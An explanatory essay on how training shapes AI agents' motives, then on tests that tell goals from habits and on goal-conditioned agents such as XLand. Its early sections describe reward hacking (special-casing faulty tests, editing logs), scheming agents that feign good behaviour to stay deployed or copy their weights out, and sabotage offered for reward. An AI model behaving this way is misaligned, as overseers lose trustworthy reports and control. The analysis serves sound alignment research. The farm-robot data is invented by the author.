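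Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the work. Higher reward gives the patterns that produced it more influence once the company deploys the agent, and that influence then affects the world. They judge how strongly training selects a motive by where the thing it aims for falls in this chain of causes. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number in the log files. If it gets one by passing tests, its training reward also rises, and training strengthens the motive. If it edits the log files without affecting the reward used in training, the edit doesn't strengthen the motive.

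Three families of motives can earn the highest possible reward in this example:

- Fitness-seeking. The agent wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) lists several versions. An agent might want reward for the whole episode, the return that follows its present action, or influence over how the deployed system behaves. Training on language models typically gives one reward at the end of an episode, in which case the first two are indistinguishable.
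- Scheming. The agent has a long-term goal, such as making paperclips for decades, and earns reward because that helps it get deployed with its goal intact.
- A mixture of motivations. The agent has several narrower motives that together produce the most rewarded behaviour. Some of them may seldom matter, like a desire to pass faulty tests. Others may be active only in certain contexts, as in a model that Anthropic researchers trained, which cheats when coding and behaves well in chat.

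The motive developers intended may not be on this list. For example, an agent might be trained to write small programs. In 90 of every 100 training tasks, the tests are correct. In the other 10, one test requires a wrong answer, and the agent can pass it only by adding a special case to its code. Reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that only wants to write what the user asked for averages 0.90, because it fails the faulty tests.

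The mixture in the following table has two motives, one for writing what the user asked for and a stronger one for making any visible test pass. In the last row, the developers credibly offer high reward for sabotaging the user's program.

| Situation | Reward-seeker | Mixture | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | Correct code, reward 1 | Correct code, reward 1 | Correct code, reward 1 |
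| Faulty tests | Special case, reward 1 | Special case, reward 1 | Special case, reward 1 |
| Average in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No grader | Unclear | Correct code | Whatever serves its long-term goal |
| Reward for sabotage | Sabotages | Correct code | Probably refuses, to stay deployed |

The three would earn the same rewards however long they trained on the same 100 tasks. After training, the mixture writes correct code when there are no tests to satisfy, because its other motive doesn't apply. The reward-seeker is harder to predict. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that always act as if they might be in training from those whose other motives gain influence as they become more confident that they aren't. The first kind would keep writing code to satisfy an imagined grader, while the second might do almost anything, depending on its other motives.

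Mallen and Shlegeris call experiments like the one in the last row "honest tests". They expect a reward-seeker to accept the offer even if it knows that developers will try to remove this tendency afterwards. An agent that wants influence in deployment would refuse for the same reason as the schemer. In practice, an agent may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer, so a refusal is weak evidence about its goals.

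The table also makes the mixture look more definite than it is. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge in a footnote that a collection of context-dependent motives can describe any behaviour. If the agent had sabotaged the program, we could have added a third motive, to commit sabotage under those exact conditions. The mixture hypothesis therefore makes predictions only if someone specifies the motives in advance, or at least limits their number.

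### One general motive or several narrow ones

If two motives earn equal reward, the reward can't explain why training produces one rather than the other. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, which starts from prior odds and updates them on evidence. Suppose training is initially ten times as likely to form the mixture as the reward-seeker. If both earn an average reward of 1.00, the odds are still ten to one.

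The most convincing argument for a general motive is that it helps on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose the developers add tasks on which the reward model gives higher scores to code with plenty of comments. The mixture has no motive for writing comments and loses reward until it acquires one. A reward-seeker that knows how the reward model works adds comments immediately, and training strengthens its motive to seek reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models, which learn general patterns more than they memorise particular texts because a general pattern is useful in many more places and so gets strengthened more often.

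The earlier formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, each of which activates its own specialised computation, and a general computation, "this will earn reward", is active in all ten. All weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the network succeeds once at each task, with a return of 1 each time. Each specialised weight reaches between 0.04 and 0.05, and the general weight about 0.45. On an eleventh kind of task, the general computation alone raises the probability of the rewarded action from 50% to 61%. Turner allowed for this possibility in 2022, but added that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. The effect also requires a network that can work out what will earn reward on a new task, which the maze-running mouse can't do.

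Simplicity is a weaker argument for generality. A single goal might take fewer of the network's parameters to represent than a long list of motives. But a reward-seeker also needs parameters for knowledge about graders and for reasoning from the goal to an action, so a goal with a short description doesn't guarantee a simple network.

If training does favour one general motive, it is unclear which one. Many long-term goals would lead an agent to behave well in training, and some researchers take their number as a reason to expect scheming. But their number is weak evidence unless we know how likely a network is to form each one. Redwood Research gives an argument against scheming. A schemer needs the extra reasoning "earn reward only because it helps my goal, and stop if it doesn't". If the second half never applies during training, the network may lose it through disuse and become a plain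 fitness-seeker.

The first reason to expect many motives is that there can be several graders. If a company uses only a fixed reward model and test cases, an agent with one motive for each could get the top score. Narrow motives may also be faster, since "make the visible tests pass" takes less computation than working out what the grader rewards and then how to produce it. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo answers a similar argument about speed by pointing out that an agent can reason from a broad value once, store the conclusion and reuse it. That is a fair reply, but an agent that mostly relies on stored conclusions will behave like an agent with many narrow motives most of the time. Its broad motive would show only when a stored conclusion stopped working and the agent replaced it.

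Language models also start reinforcement learning with habits they learned by imitating human text, and Mallen and Shlegeris think these still affect the behaviour of current models considerably. Training doesn't search every possible behaviour, so a model may never discover some ways of cheating that would have been rewarded. The order in which an agent tries things can matter too. If it tries a crude cheat early on and gets caught a few times, it may stop cheating and never find the subtle version that would have gone unnoticed. In the example above, the agent with the intended motive averages 0.90, but training can't push it towards writing special cases until it has written one.

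Much therefore depends on how varied the graders are and how much the agent knows about them. A mouse that sees only mazes has neither the need nor the means to form a general concept of reward. A language model trained on thousands of differently graded tasks may have both, but it also starts with many human motives from pretraining. Neither argument nor observation has settled which influence is stronger. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) concludes of one OpenAI model that looked like a reward-seeker late in its training that "we can't tell what it is".

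### Whether reflection merges motives

An agent that starts with many motives might combine them later. Ngo defines value systematization as learning to treat one's previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. An AI that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power over the world. Ordinary training updates could cause this, or the agent could reason about its values and training could then build the conclusions into its weights.

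Merging separate habits into one goal can help an agent handle situations that none of the habits cover. Suppose a much cleverer mouse freezes when it hears rustling and avoids open ground. If it realises that both habits protect it from being eaten, it can work out what to do about an owl, which neither habit covers. Ngo makes a related point that rules often don't determine what to do when they conflict or when the situation is new.

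Ngo also argues that simplicity competes with conservatism, his term for preserving existing values and goals. For example, people rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food. He expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have fewer constraints on size and data and so need simplicity less. Values can also become narrower. If an AI that values resources is trained further in settings where money is the only resource, it might keep the desire for money and lose the broader desire for resources.

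Turner disagrees that planning eventually takes over from the shards and turns them into one objective to maximise. He sees utility more as a way to measure trade-offs, for instance between opportunities to eat ice cream and opportunities to make diamonds. He also doubts that an agent with a shard for caring about people would adopt a plan in which people die, because that shard would count against the plan.

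This dispute is partly about what merging means. If an agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a single utility function describes them, but that function can have separate terms for ice cream and diamonds. Someone could change the weight on one without changing the other. Arguments that reflection makes an agent more consistent therefore support a single utility function, but they don't show that the agent ends up with a single goal. Ngo's power-seeking AI has merged its motives into a single goal, because it now values curiosity and stockpiling only as ways of gaining power.

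Reflection could also protect existing goals. In Turner's essay, the trash-collecting robot foresees that it would stop putting trash away if it came to care about the button, so it leaves the button alone. This works only if the robot predicts the change correctly and its concern for trash outweighs any curiosity about the button.

Reward-seeking may be one of the motives least likely to survive reflection. Reward has no obvious meaning once training stops, and Redwood Research argues that an agent that cares only about its current reward has little interest in passing that motive on. Even a weak long-term goal in the same agent might then prevail. Paul Christiano has suggested that an AI could instead care about the reward it would get if its current episode were part of training. Ngo thinks this goal is too poorly defined to last, and compares it to asking people in a surreal dream what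 they would do if the dream were real.

### Where the predictions differ

If shard theory is right, the history of reinforcement in each context should predict what an agent pursues there. A mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in mazes with green walls and gems in mazes with blue walls should favour cheese in green mazes and gems in blue ones. In a maze with walls of both colours, both goals should affect its choice. Changing either goal should mostly require further training, and the change should be strongest in situations that resemble that training.

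A reward-seeker's behaviour should depend much less on such associations. Like the mouse that switches to gems, it would change its behaviour when it learned of a new scoring rule, and it should do so in every task that uses the same grader. It might appear to have many revisable goals, when all of them were means to one standing goal. An influence-seeking agent, by contrast, would give up reward whenever accepting it would get the agent replaced. A schemer might give up even its deployment if something else, such as copying its weights to a computer outside the company's control, served its long-term goal better.

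If training produces a mixture of goals instead, the agent should behave badly in some ways but not others. An agent that has learned to exploit faulty tests might do so skilfully but never try to manipulate a human reviewer, even where that would get more reward. A reward-seeker with the same abilities would try whichever worked better.

If reflection merges motives, an agent that has more time to think and can retain its conclusions should behave more uniformly across contexts, and its goals should become harder to change one at a time. On Turner's view, the same agent would get better at finding plans that satisfy several of its values together, and it would still give up some ice cream for enough diamonds.

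## How to tell whether an agent has several goals

A single utility function can describe all of a consistent agent's choices, whether the agent has one goal or twenty. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning use an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it seems to maximise, but they face an identifiability problem because many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that adding the same amount to every state's reward changes nothing, and that an agent doesn't care whether it counts in dollars or cents. The rest is harder to dismiss. Imagine a corridor of three squares, with a mouse on the first and cheese on the last, where the run ends. With a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and a discount of 0.9, the mouse does best to walk straight there. Now suppose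 it gets nothing for the cheese, but 0.9 for stepping onto the middle square, −0.1 for each step it waits there and −1 for turning back. It still does best to walk straight to the cheese, because that is the only free way off the middle square. The second reward comes from the first by the formula

$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

with V equal to 1 on the middle square and 0 elsewhere. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), behaviour determines the reward only up to the choice of V, which is arbitrary. Abel and Ho describe the same structure in a runner who prepares for a marathon by trying to beat yesterday's time. The runner must also dislike getting slower, or the best plan would be to slow down and improve again for ever.

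Watching the agent in more situations helps an observer narrow down its reward. If someone moves the cheese behind the mouse, a mouse with the first reward turns round, while a mouse with the second still goes to the middle square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that one task leaves infinitely many candidate rewards, but two rewards that give the same best behaviour in every possible task can differ only by a constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that an observer often doesn't need to find a unique reward, because all the remaining candidates may lead to the same outcome. But even a unique reward wouldn't show how many goals the agent has, because the same function can be written with one term or fifty.

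### Goals as parts that change separately

The claim that an agent has several goals is therefore testable only if it means that the agent has parts that can change separately. The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed dividing any mental process into parts this way. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a test that requires one experimental change that affects only the first of two parts and another that affects only the second. The mouse that seeks cheese and avoids cats would pass if one change affected only its interest in cheese and another only its caution. The parts needn't be in different places in the network. *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models* (Kersten, 2016) emphasizes that Sternberg's modules are processes, not physical components.

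Such a mouse still has one utility function, with a term for cheese and a term for cats. This doesn't conflict with the criterion, which concerns how the agent would change, because its present utility function doesn't describe that. A second mouse might care only about staying alive and work out from this how much to value cheese and fear cats. The two mice could make identical choices today. But if the second mouse came to care less about its life, it would value cheese less and fear cats less, whereas the first mouse could change in either respect alone.

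Inferring separate parts from data is less secure. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's work, notes that his theory predicts data from modules, while experimenters usually want to infer modules from data. Suppose a mouse becomes less motivated, which lowers the score of every action by 1. Under the logistic rule used earlier, an action with a score of 0 falls from 50% to 27%, but one with a score of 4 falls only from 98% to 95%. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a change in one goal. Testing both directions helps, as does avoiding choices that are already near 0% or 100%.

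### An imaginary farm robot

The tests are easier to compare on one agent, so this section applies them to an imaginary simulated robot. During its training, each day had either eggs in a henhouse or weeds in a garden, never both, and began with a notice that read "eggs" or "weeds". The robot put whatever it collected in a cart and got a reward of 1 per item. It can also read other short notices. All the choice frequencies given for it are invented.

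It may have two standing goals, but there are four rival explanations of its record:

- One goal reached by several means. The robot seeks a full cart, and eggs and weeds both fill it.
- A set of habits. The sight of the henhouse triggers one routine and the sight of the garden another.
- A supplied goal. The robot does what the notice tells it and has no standing interest in either item.
- Pursuit of reward. The robot collects whatever it believes the scoring program pays for.

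The simplest test is to give the agent a choice that never came up in training. Experimenters put eggs and weeds in one yard, at equal distances from the robot, and leave the notice blank. The robot goes for the eggs 60 times in 100. This falls to 35 when the eggs are twice as far away, and rises to 55 when there are also twice as many of them. By repeating the test with many pairs of goals, experimenters can give each goal a score like a chess player's Elo rating.

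A robot with only a supplied goal should have no steady preference when the notice is blank. A robot acting from habit should choose based on irrelevant details, such as which building it is facing, much more than on the number of eggs. But a robot that wants a full cart would also weigh distance against quantity, and so would a reward-seeker. A graded choice can also come from uncertainty, because a robot that can't tell which item is nearer will split its choices whatever it values.

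### Devaluing one outcome

Experimental psychologists developed a test that distinguishes goals from habits by making the outcome of an action less desirable. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the test's first use, by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. When given the lever again, these rats pressed it less than rats that had received the pellets and injections at separate times.

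In the final test, the lever delivered no pellets. If it had, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, the rat had to combine what it had learned about the lever with what it had learned about the food. A rat with a habit keeps pressing even though it would refuse the pellet.

Training can produce either habits or goal-directed behaviour. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded lever presses can create a habit in the usual set-up. In another experiment, rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. When about half the tones brought no pellets, the rats' behaviour was still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats that could earn a pellet in every tone formed a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending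 to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings could restore goal-directed behaviour after a habit had formed.

*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) describes a two-lever version that also gives rats a new choice. The rats learn in separate sessions that one lever gives food pellets and another gives sucrose solution. They then eat as much as they like of one food before being offered both levers together for the first time. They press the lever for the other food more.

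A goal can look like a habit in the test if the devaluation is too weak. In several studies, people learned to press keys for two snacks, ate their fill of one, and often kept pressing for it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of them still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of the 107 students in the main analysis behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like pressing was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well.

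The answer can also depend on which action the experimenters measure. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose solution. They made half of the rats ill straight after a session with sucrose and the other half six hours later, too late to devalue it. In the test, the rats made ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first about as often. In a second experiment, they made all the rats ill straight after the sucrose, then let some taste it again before the test and gave the others only water. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than those given water. Anyone who had measured only the first action, without letting the rats taste the sucrose again, would have concluded that it was a habit.

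Experimenters can place the farm robot beside the cart with an egg already in its gripper, penalise it for putting the egg in the cart, and then freeze its weights. The robot never visits the henhouse during this phase. Afterwards it chooses eggs 15 times in 100 instead of 60. This drop is expected if the robot has a goal, whereas a habit of walking to the henhouse should persist. However, a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so the penalty might make the robot avoid anything that looks like an egg, even if it doesn't predict what will happen at the cart. Putting a stone painted like an egg on the henhouse path would help to check this.

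### Changing each goal in turn

To meet Sternberg's criterion, experimenters need to penalise the weeds in a second copy of the robot as well. They can make such changes by further training or by editing the network's internal activity. They then offer one item at a time, with the charger as the alternative. The invented results, out of 100 trials, are:

| Copy of the robot | Fetches eggs | Pulls weeds |
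|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 79 |
| After the egg penalty | 24 | 77 |
| After the weed penalty | 81 | 21 |

This is strong evidence against a single habit or a general loss of motivation, but weaker evidence against a single goal. A robot that only wanted a full cart would give the same results if it somehow learned from the penalty that eggs no longer counted towards filling it. An agent with one goal can stop using one means to it and keep using the others, if its beliefs about that means change.

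A pile of easy-to-load stones beside the cart can help distinguish these cases. A robot that wants a full cart should load the stones. A reward-seeker should also load them if a credible notice says that the scoring program now gives points only for stones. The robot loads stones 4 times in 100 without the notice and 6 times in 100 with it. This doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because the robot may not have believed the notice.

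### Combining goals and changing beliefs

An agent with two goals should be able to plan for both. In Abel and Ho's example of the rat and its cheeses, the danger is that it will combine two behaviours instead. They write this as

$$\pi_A^* \oplus \pi_B^* \neq \pi_{A \oplus B}^*$$

where the left side combines the best policies for goals A and B, and the right side is the best policy for the combined goal. Suppose the big cheese is 10 metres ahead, and the two small ones are 5 metres ahead and 3 metres to either side. Averaging the rat's two initial headings sends it straight forward, and it collects one cheese in 10 metres. The shortest route to all three, finishing at the big one, is about 17.7 metres. No average of the two original routes includes the 6-metre walk between the small cheeses.

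In the robot's version of the test, a path to the left leads to an egg, a path to the right leads to a weed, and there is a wall straight ahead. A gate behind the robot leads to a yard with both an egg and a weed, and the robot has time for only one trip. If it averaged its two routines, it would hit the wall, and if it switched between them, it would get only one item. The robot takes the gate 72 times in 100. Experimenters need to choose the layout carefully, because in many yards a robot that went to the nearest item each time would also collect everything. A robot whose only goal was a full cart would also pass this test.

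An agent's goals should also combine with new beliefs. In an animal test called contingency degradation, experimenters start giving food whether or not the animal presses the lever. This changes what the animal has reason to believe about the lever, whereas devaluation changes how much it wants the food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that the animal presses less after degradation, which suggests that it keeps track of what its action causes.

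A false notice that the hens have moved to the shed serves the same purpose for the robot. After reading it, the robot looks for eggs in the shed on 80 of 100 trips, but it might be treating the word "shed" as an instruction. The copy with the egg penalty is a check on this because it has no reason to seek out the hens. It goes to the shed only 12 times. Højmark and colleagues similarly change language models' beliefs about the grader to test for reward-seeking.

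Agents with the same goal can also act differently because they have different beliefs, so a surprising choice in a new situation is not enough to show that an agent has another goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of both in its training environment. They describe two internal models of the patients that the AI could have, both consistent with everything an observer could see in training. The models differ on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has artificially fixed. In the first model, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. In the second, the rates are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. With the same goal, the AI would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the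 second. The paper's theorems specify when an observer can at least rule out some choices, which is easier if the new condition was already common in training.

### Testing each kind of revision

Each way of revising a goal needs its own comparison:

- Instruction. With a notice that reads "weeds", the robot chooses weeds 95 times in 100. When the notice is blank again, it returns to 40. The instruction overrode its standing goals without changing them. A robot that stayed by its charger once the notice was blank would have had only a supplied goal.
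- New information. If a notice announces that the eggs are rotten and the robot stops collecting them, it probably wanted eggs for some further purpose. This robot still chooses them 58 times in 100. Eggs seem to be an end in themselves for it, although it may just not know what is wrong with rotten eggs.
- Internal state. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of a rat that prefers routes to food when hungry and routes to water when thirsty. Suppose a gauge tells the robot how many eggs are in its store, and its choice of eggs falls from 60 to 20 as the gauge rises. To distinguish weighing from a fixed rule with two branches, experimenters should try intermediate readings together with distances that the robot never met at those readings.
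- Further training. The egg penalty changed the robot's choices in its home yard. Testing it in a yard that looks quite different would show whether the goal has changed or only its behaviour in one place.
- The agent's own reflection. One copy gets a long time to think and a memory for its conclusions, but no new information, reward or training. The other gets no extra time. The copies choose eggs 61 and 60 times in 100, so there is no sign of revision. Had they differed, the first might only have become better at planning, so the useful comparison is between outcomes that both copies already know how to reach.

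### Measures of goal-directedness

Some researchers want a single score for how strongly an agent pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define one called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two predictions of the agent's behaviour. One assumes that the agent pursues a given utility function with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The other assumes that it acts completely at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best goal-based prediction also gives 0.8, so

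$$\text{MEG} = (0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. They have to leave out the agent's own actions, because any agent that acts predictably counts as fully goal-directed towards them. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a means can look like an end. If the robot affects the farmer's breakfast only by putting eggs in the cart, it must score at least as high for eggs as for breakfast. MEG also describes behaviour in only one set of situations, so it can't distinguish a real goal from one that merely coincided with it in those situations.

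One remedy is to make a means useless for its end and see whether the agent still pursues it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid on which it sometimes needed a key to open a door. It always fetched the key when there was a door. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. So the agent treated the key mostly as a means, but also had some tendency to pick it up regardless of its use. They suggest this tendency may come from an association between keys and progress in games. It could be a habit or a weak standing goal, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

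Mistakes are also hard to interpret, because an agent that fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Everitt and colleagues address the same problem by first estimating an agent's abilities, then measuring how fully it uses them.

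Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If a grid has no cheese, for example, wandering is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. This problem seems manageable, because MEG is 0 there, and MacDermott and colleagues already interpret a low score as a lack of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious, because it is unclear whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

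Checking which goals can be changed separately partly answers the question of how many an agent has. If someone could make the robot lose interest in brown eggs without affecting its interest in white ones, then "eggs" would be two goals. The tests can therefore support the claim that an agent has at least two goals, relative to the changes the experimenters tried, but they can't establish an exact number.

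Current scores may also be poor measures of whether an agent can revise its goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which assesses whether a system keeps a stable goal under ambiguity and resists attempts to redirect it. An agent that changed its goals for good reasons could score badly on this test.

### The tests side by side

Each of the four rivals fails at least one of these tests, but none of the tests rules out all four.

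| Test | Result expected from several standing goals | Rivals that could give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| New choice between two outcomes | Steady preference that varies with distance and amount | One goal with several means; reward |
| Devaluation of one outcome | Fewer actions towards it, before any new feedback | One goal with several means; reward |
| Changing each goal in turn | Only the matching choices change, in both directions | One goal with several means; reward |
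| Cheap substitute that fills the cart or earns reward | Mostly ignored | Habits; supplied goal |
| Composition | A new route that serves both goals | One goal with several means; reward; supplied goal |
| Changed belief | A new route, but only to an outcome the agent still values | One goal with several means; reward; supplied goal |
| No instruction | Pursues both outcomes anyway | One goal with several means; habits; reward |

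## Game and robot agents trained on many goals

Most deep reinforcement learning systems that handle many goals are goal-conditioned policies, like the farm robot when its notice has something written on it. Researchers have used this approach with target positions for a robot arm, hundreds of thousands of generated games, and open-ended instructions in English. The results show how many outcomes one network can learn to achieve and how easily someone can switch it between them. They provide much less evidence about standing goals, because the agent nearly always has an instruction.

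### How one network learns many goals

A universal value function takes the goal as an input alongside the state, so the same square of a maze can have a high value when the goal is "cheese" and a low one when it is "gem". *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a common design. One part of the network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and a third combines the two lists:

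$$Q(s,a,g) = h(\varphi_x(s,a),\ \varphi_g(g))$$

Here Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. All goals share the same network, so practice moving a box to one spot on a table also improves the estimates for nearby spots.

A network trained on randomly chosen goals and rewarded only for reaching them often fails to learn, because it rarely reaches one by chance. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this most simply with a row of bits, each either 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 on every step until the row matches a target setting. With 40 bits there are over a trillion settings, so an untrained agent almost never reaches the target and gets −1 whatever it does.

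The solution is to learn from what the failed attempt did achieve. A hockey player who shoots to the right of the net has learned how to score in a net placed further right. Suppose there are four switches, all off (0000), and the target is 1110. The network flips the first switch, then the last, and runs out of time, leaving the switches at 1001.

| Move | Setting afterwards | Reward if the goal is 1110 | Reward if the goal is 1001 |
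|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first switch | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the last switch | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

When the goal is 1110, the rewards don't show that one move was better than the other. The training program stores the attempt along with a copy in which the goal is 1001 instead, so the last move in the copy succeeds. An update on the copy raises the network's estimate for flipping the last switch when the setting is 1000 and the goal is 1001, and later updates pass credit back to the first move. From many copies with different goals, the network can learn to flip any switch that doesn't match the goal, a rule that also solves 1110.

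The goal affected which moves the network chose but not what those moves did, so the relabelled copy is as accurate a record as the original. The method needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy might not have chosen. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that deep Q-learning could solve rows of up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to given positions, and their policies worked on a real arm without further training. Even when only one goal mattered, training on many could be easier than training on that one alone.

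Relabelling also affects what we should expect the network to care about. The reward for 1001 strengthens moves that the network made while its instruction was 1110. Over the whole of training, each outcome is the goal in some records and irrelevant in others. The updates therefore strengthen the connection between the goal input and the behaviour, and give the network little reason to favour any one outcome. (There is some bias, because outcomes that are easy to reach turn up more often as relabelled goals.)

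More recent work tries to find better descriptions of the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by how many steps away it is from every state. In a row of four rooms, the third room becomes the list (2, 1, 0, 1). A picture of the same room at night gives the same list, so the network doesn't treat it as a different goal. The designers' choice of description therefore partly determines what counts as one goal. The method improved performance across 20 simulated movement and manipulation tasks.

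### Goals and training in XLand

DeepMind researchers tried goal-conditioned training on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D playground with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built its goals from simple physical relations, such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of relations that must all hold at once. The reward at each step is

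$$r_g(s) = \max_i \left[ \min_j \phi_{ij}(s) \right]$$

where φ is 1 if relation j of option i holds in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum checks that every relation in an option holds, and the maximum checks that at least one option does.

One of their examples is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Suppose the player is near the yellow sphere, holds nothing and can see an empty-handed opponent. The reward is max[min(0, 1), min(1, 1, 1)] = 1. If the player picks up the purple sphere, it satisfies both options, but the reward is still 1. No option is ever worth more than another, so a good player chooses between them by how soon and how reliably it can satisfy them. An agent in XLand therefore never has to give up some of one thing for more of another, as the mouse does when it takes more risk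 for a bigger cheese.

The agent receives a first-person image, information about what it is holding and an encoding of its goal, but not the reward. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the maximum score is 900.

The final agent trained on 700,000 games. Training on a fixed mix of tasks had failed because most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Stooke and colleagues therefore changed the mix as the agent's ability changed. Before using a task, their program ran ten trial episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. Under one setting they describe, it accepted a task only if the agent beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten. Under another, it rejected any task on which the agent ever scored more than 450. The settings also changed during training, as better agents in the population replaced worse ones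 and passed on their settings with slight alterations. Without this task selection, the agent's score on its weaker games was about 65% lower.

The researchers trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. They rewarded the first two generations for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This taught the agents to change their surroundings, which they otherwise had little incentive to do because they might lose a reward they were already getting. None of the agents learned from human play, so XLand is fairly clean evidence of what reward alone can produce.

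### What the XLand agents could do

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made from 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of fellow players. The final agent got some reward on 95% of the tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. This measure is generous because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. A stricter measure compares the agent with the best known mixture of trained agents for each game. The agent reached at least 82% of that mixture's performance on nine games in ten, with a median of 112%.

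It also played hide and seek and Capture the Flag, neither of which had come up in training. Over 42 hand-made tasks, most of them unlike its training, it averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task it failed, the agent fell into a chasm between it and the object it had to reach, and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place without an escape route.

In one episode, the agent could meet its goal in any of three ways, and it seemed to change its mind about which to pursue. At first it could see a black pyramid and an orange floor, and one option was to put the pyramid on that floor. About two and a half seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. Another option was to put the pyramid near a yellow sphere, and the agent's estimate of that option's value jumped. It then took the pyramid to the sphere.

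This is a sensible response to new information, but the supplied goal stayed the same throughout and only the plan changed. The designers had also built much of the mechanism, including the comparison between options. One module of the network estimates the value of each option separately, and switches to an option's internal representation when that option's estimated value is higher than the current estimate for the whole goal. The agent learned through reward to estimate those values.

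Stooke and colleagues also tested whether an agent's goal could be revised by instruction. In 500 tasks with very simple goals, they let the agent pursue one goal for a while, then gave it another. The agent had never encountered a change of goal within an episode, yet it did almost exactly as well on the new goal as a copy whose memory they wiped when the goal changed. The old goal therefore seems not to have influenced behaviour enough to hurt performance. This is good evidence that people can redirect such an agent, and some evidence against the idea that merely pursuing a goal for a while makes it a lasting one.

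The best candidate for a standing goal comes from a different experiment. An agent had to put either of two spheres on a certain floor, while another player wanted one of those spheres on a different floor. As training went on, agents increasingly took the sphere the other player didn't need, although this didn't earn them more in that game on average. Training hadn't rewarded them for avoiding conflict itself. They may have learned to avoid it because contested objects were hard to keep in many other games.

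However, the two spheres were equally far from the floor, so avoiding conflict took no extra effort. If experimenters moved the uncontested sphere further away, they could measure how much further an agent would travel to avoid a dispute, which would help to tell a goal from a habit.

### AdA and learning within a task

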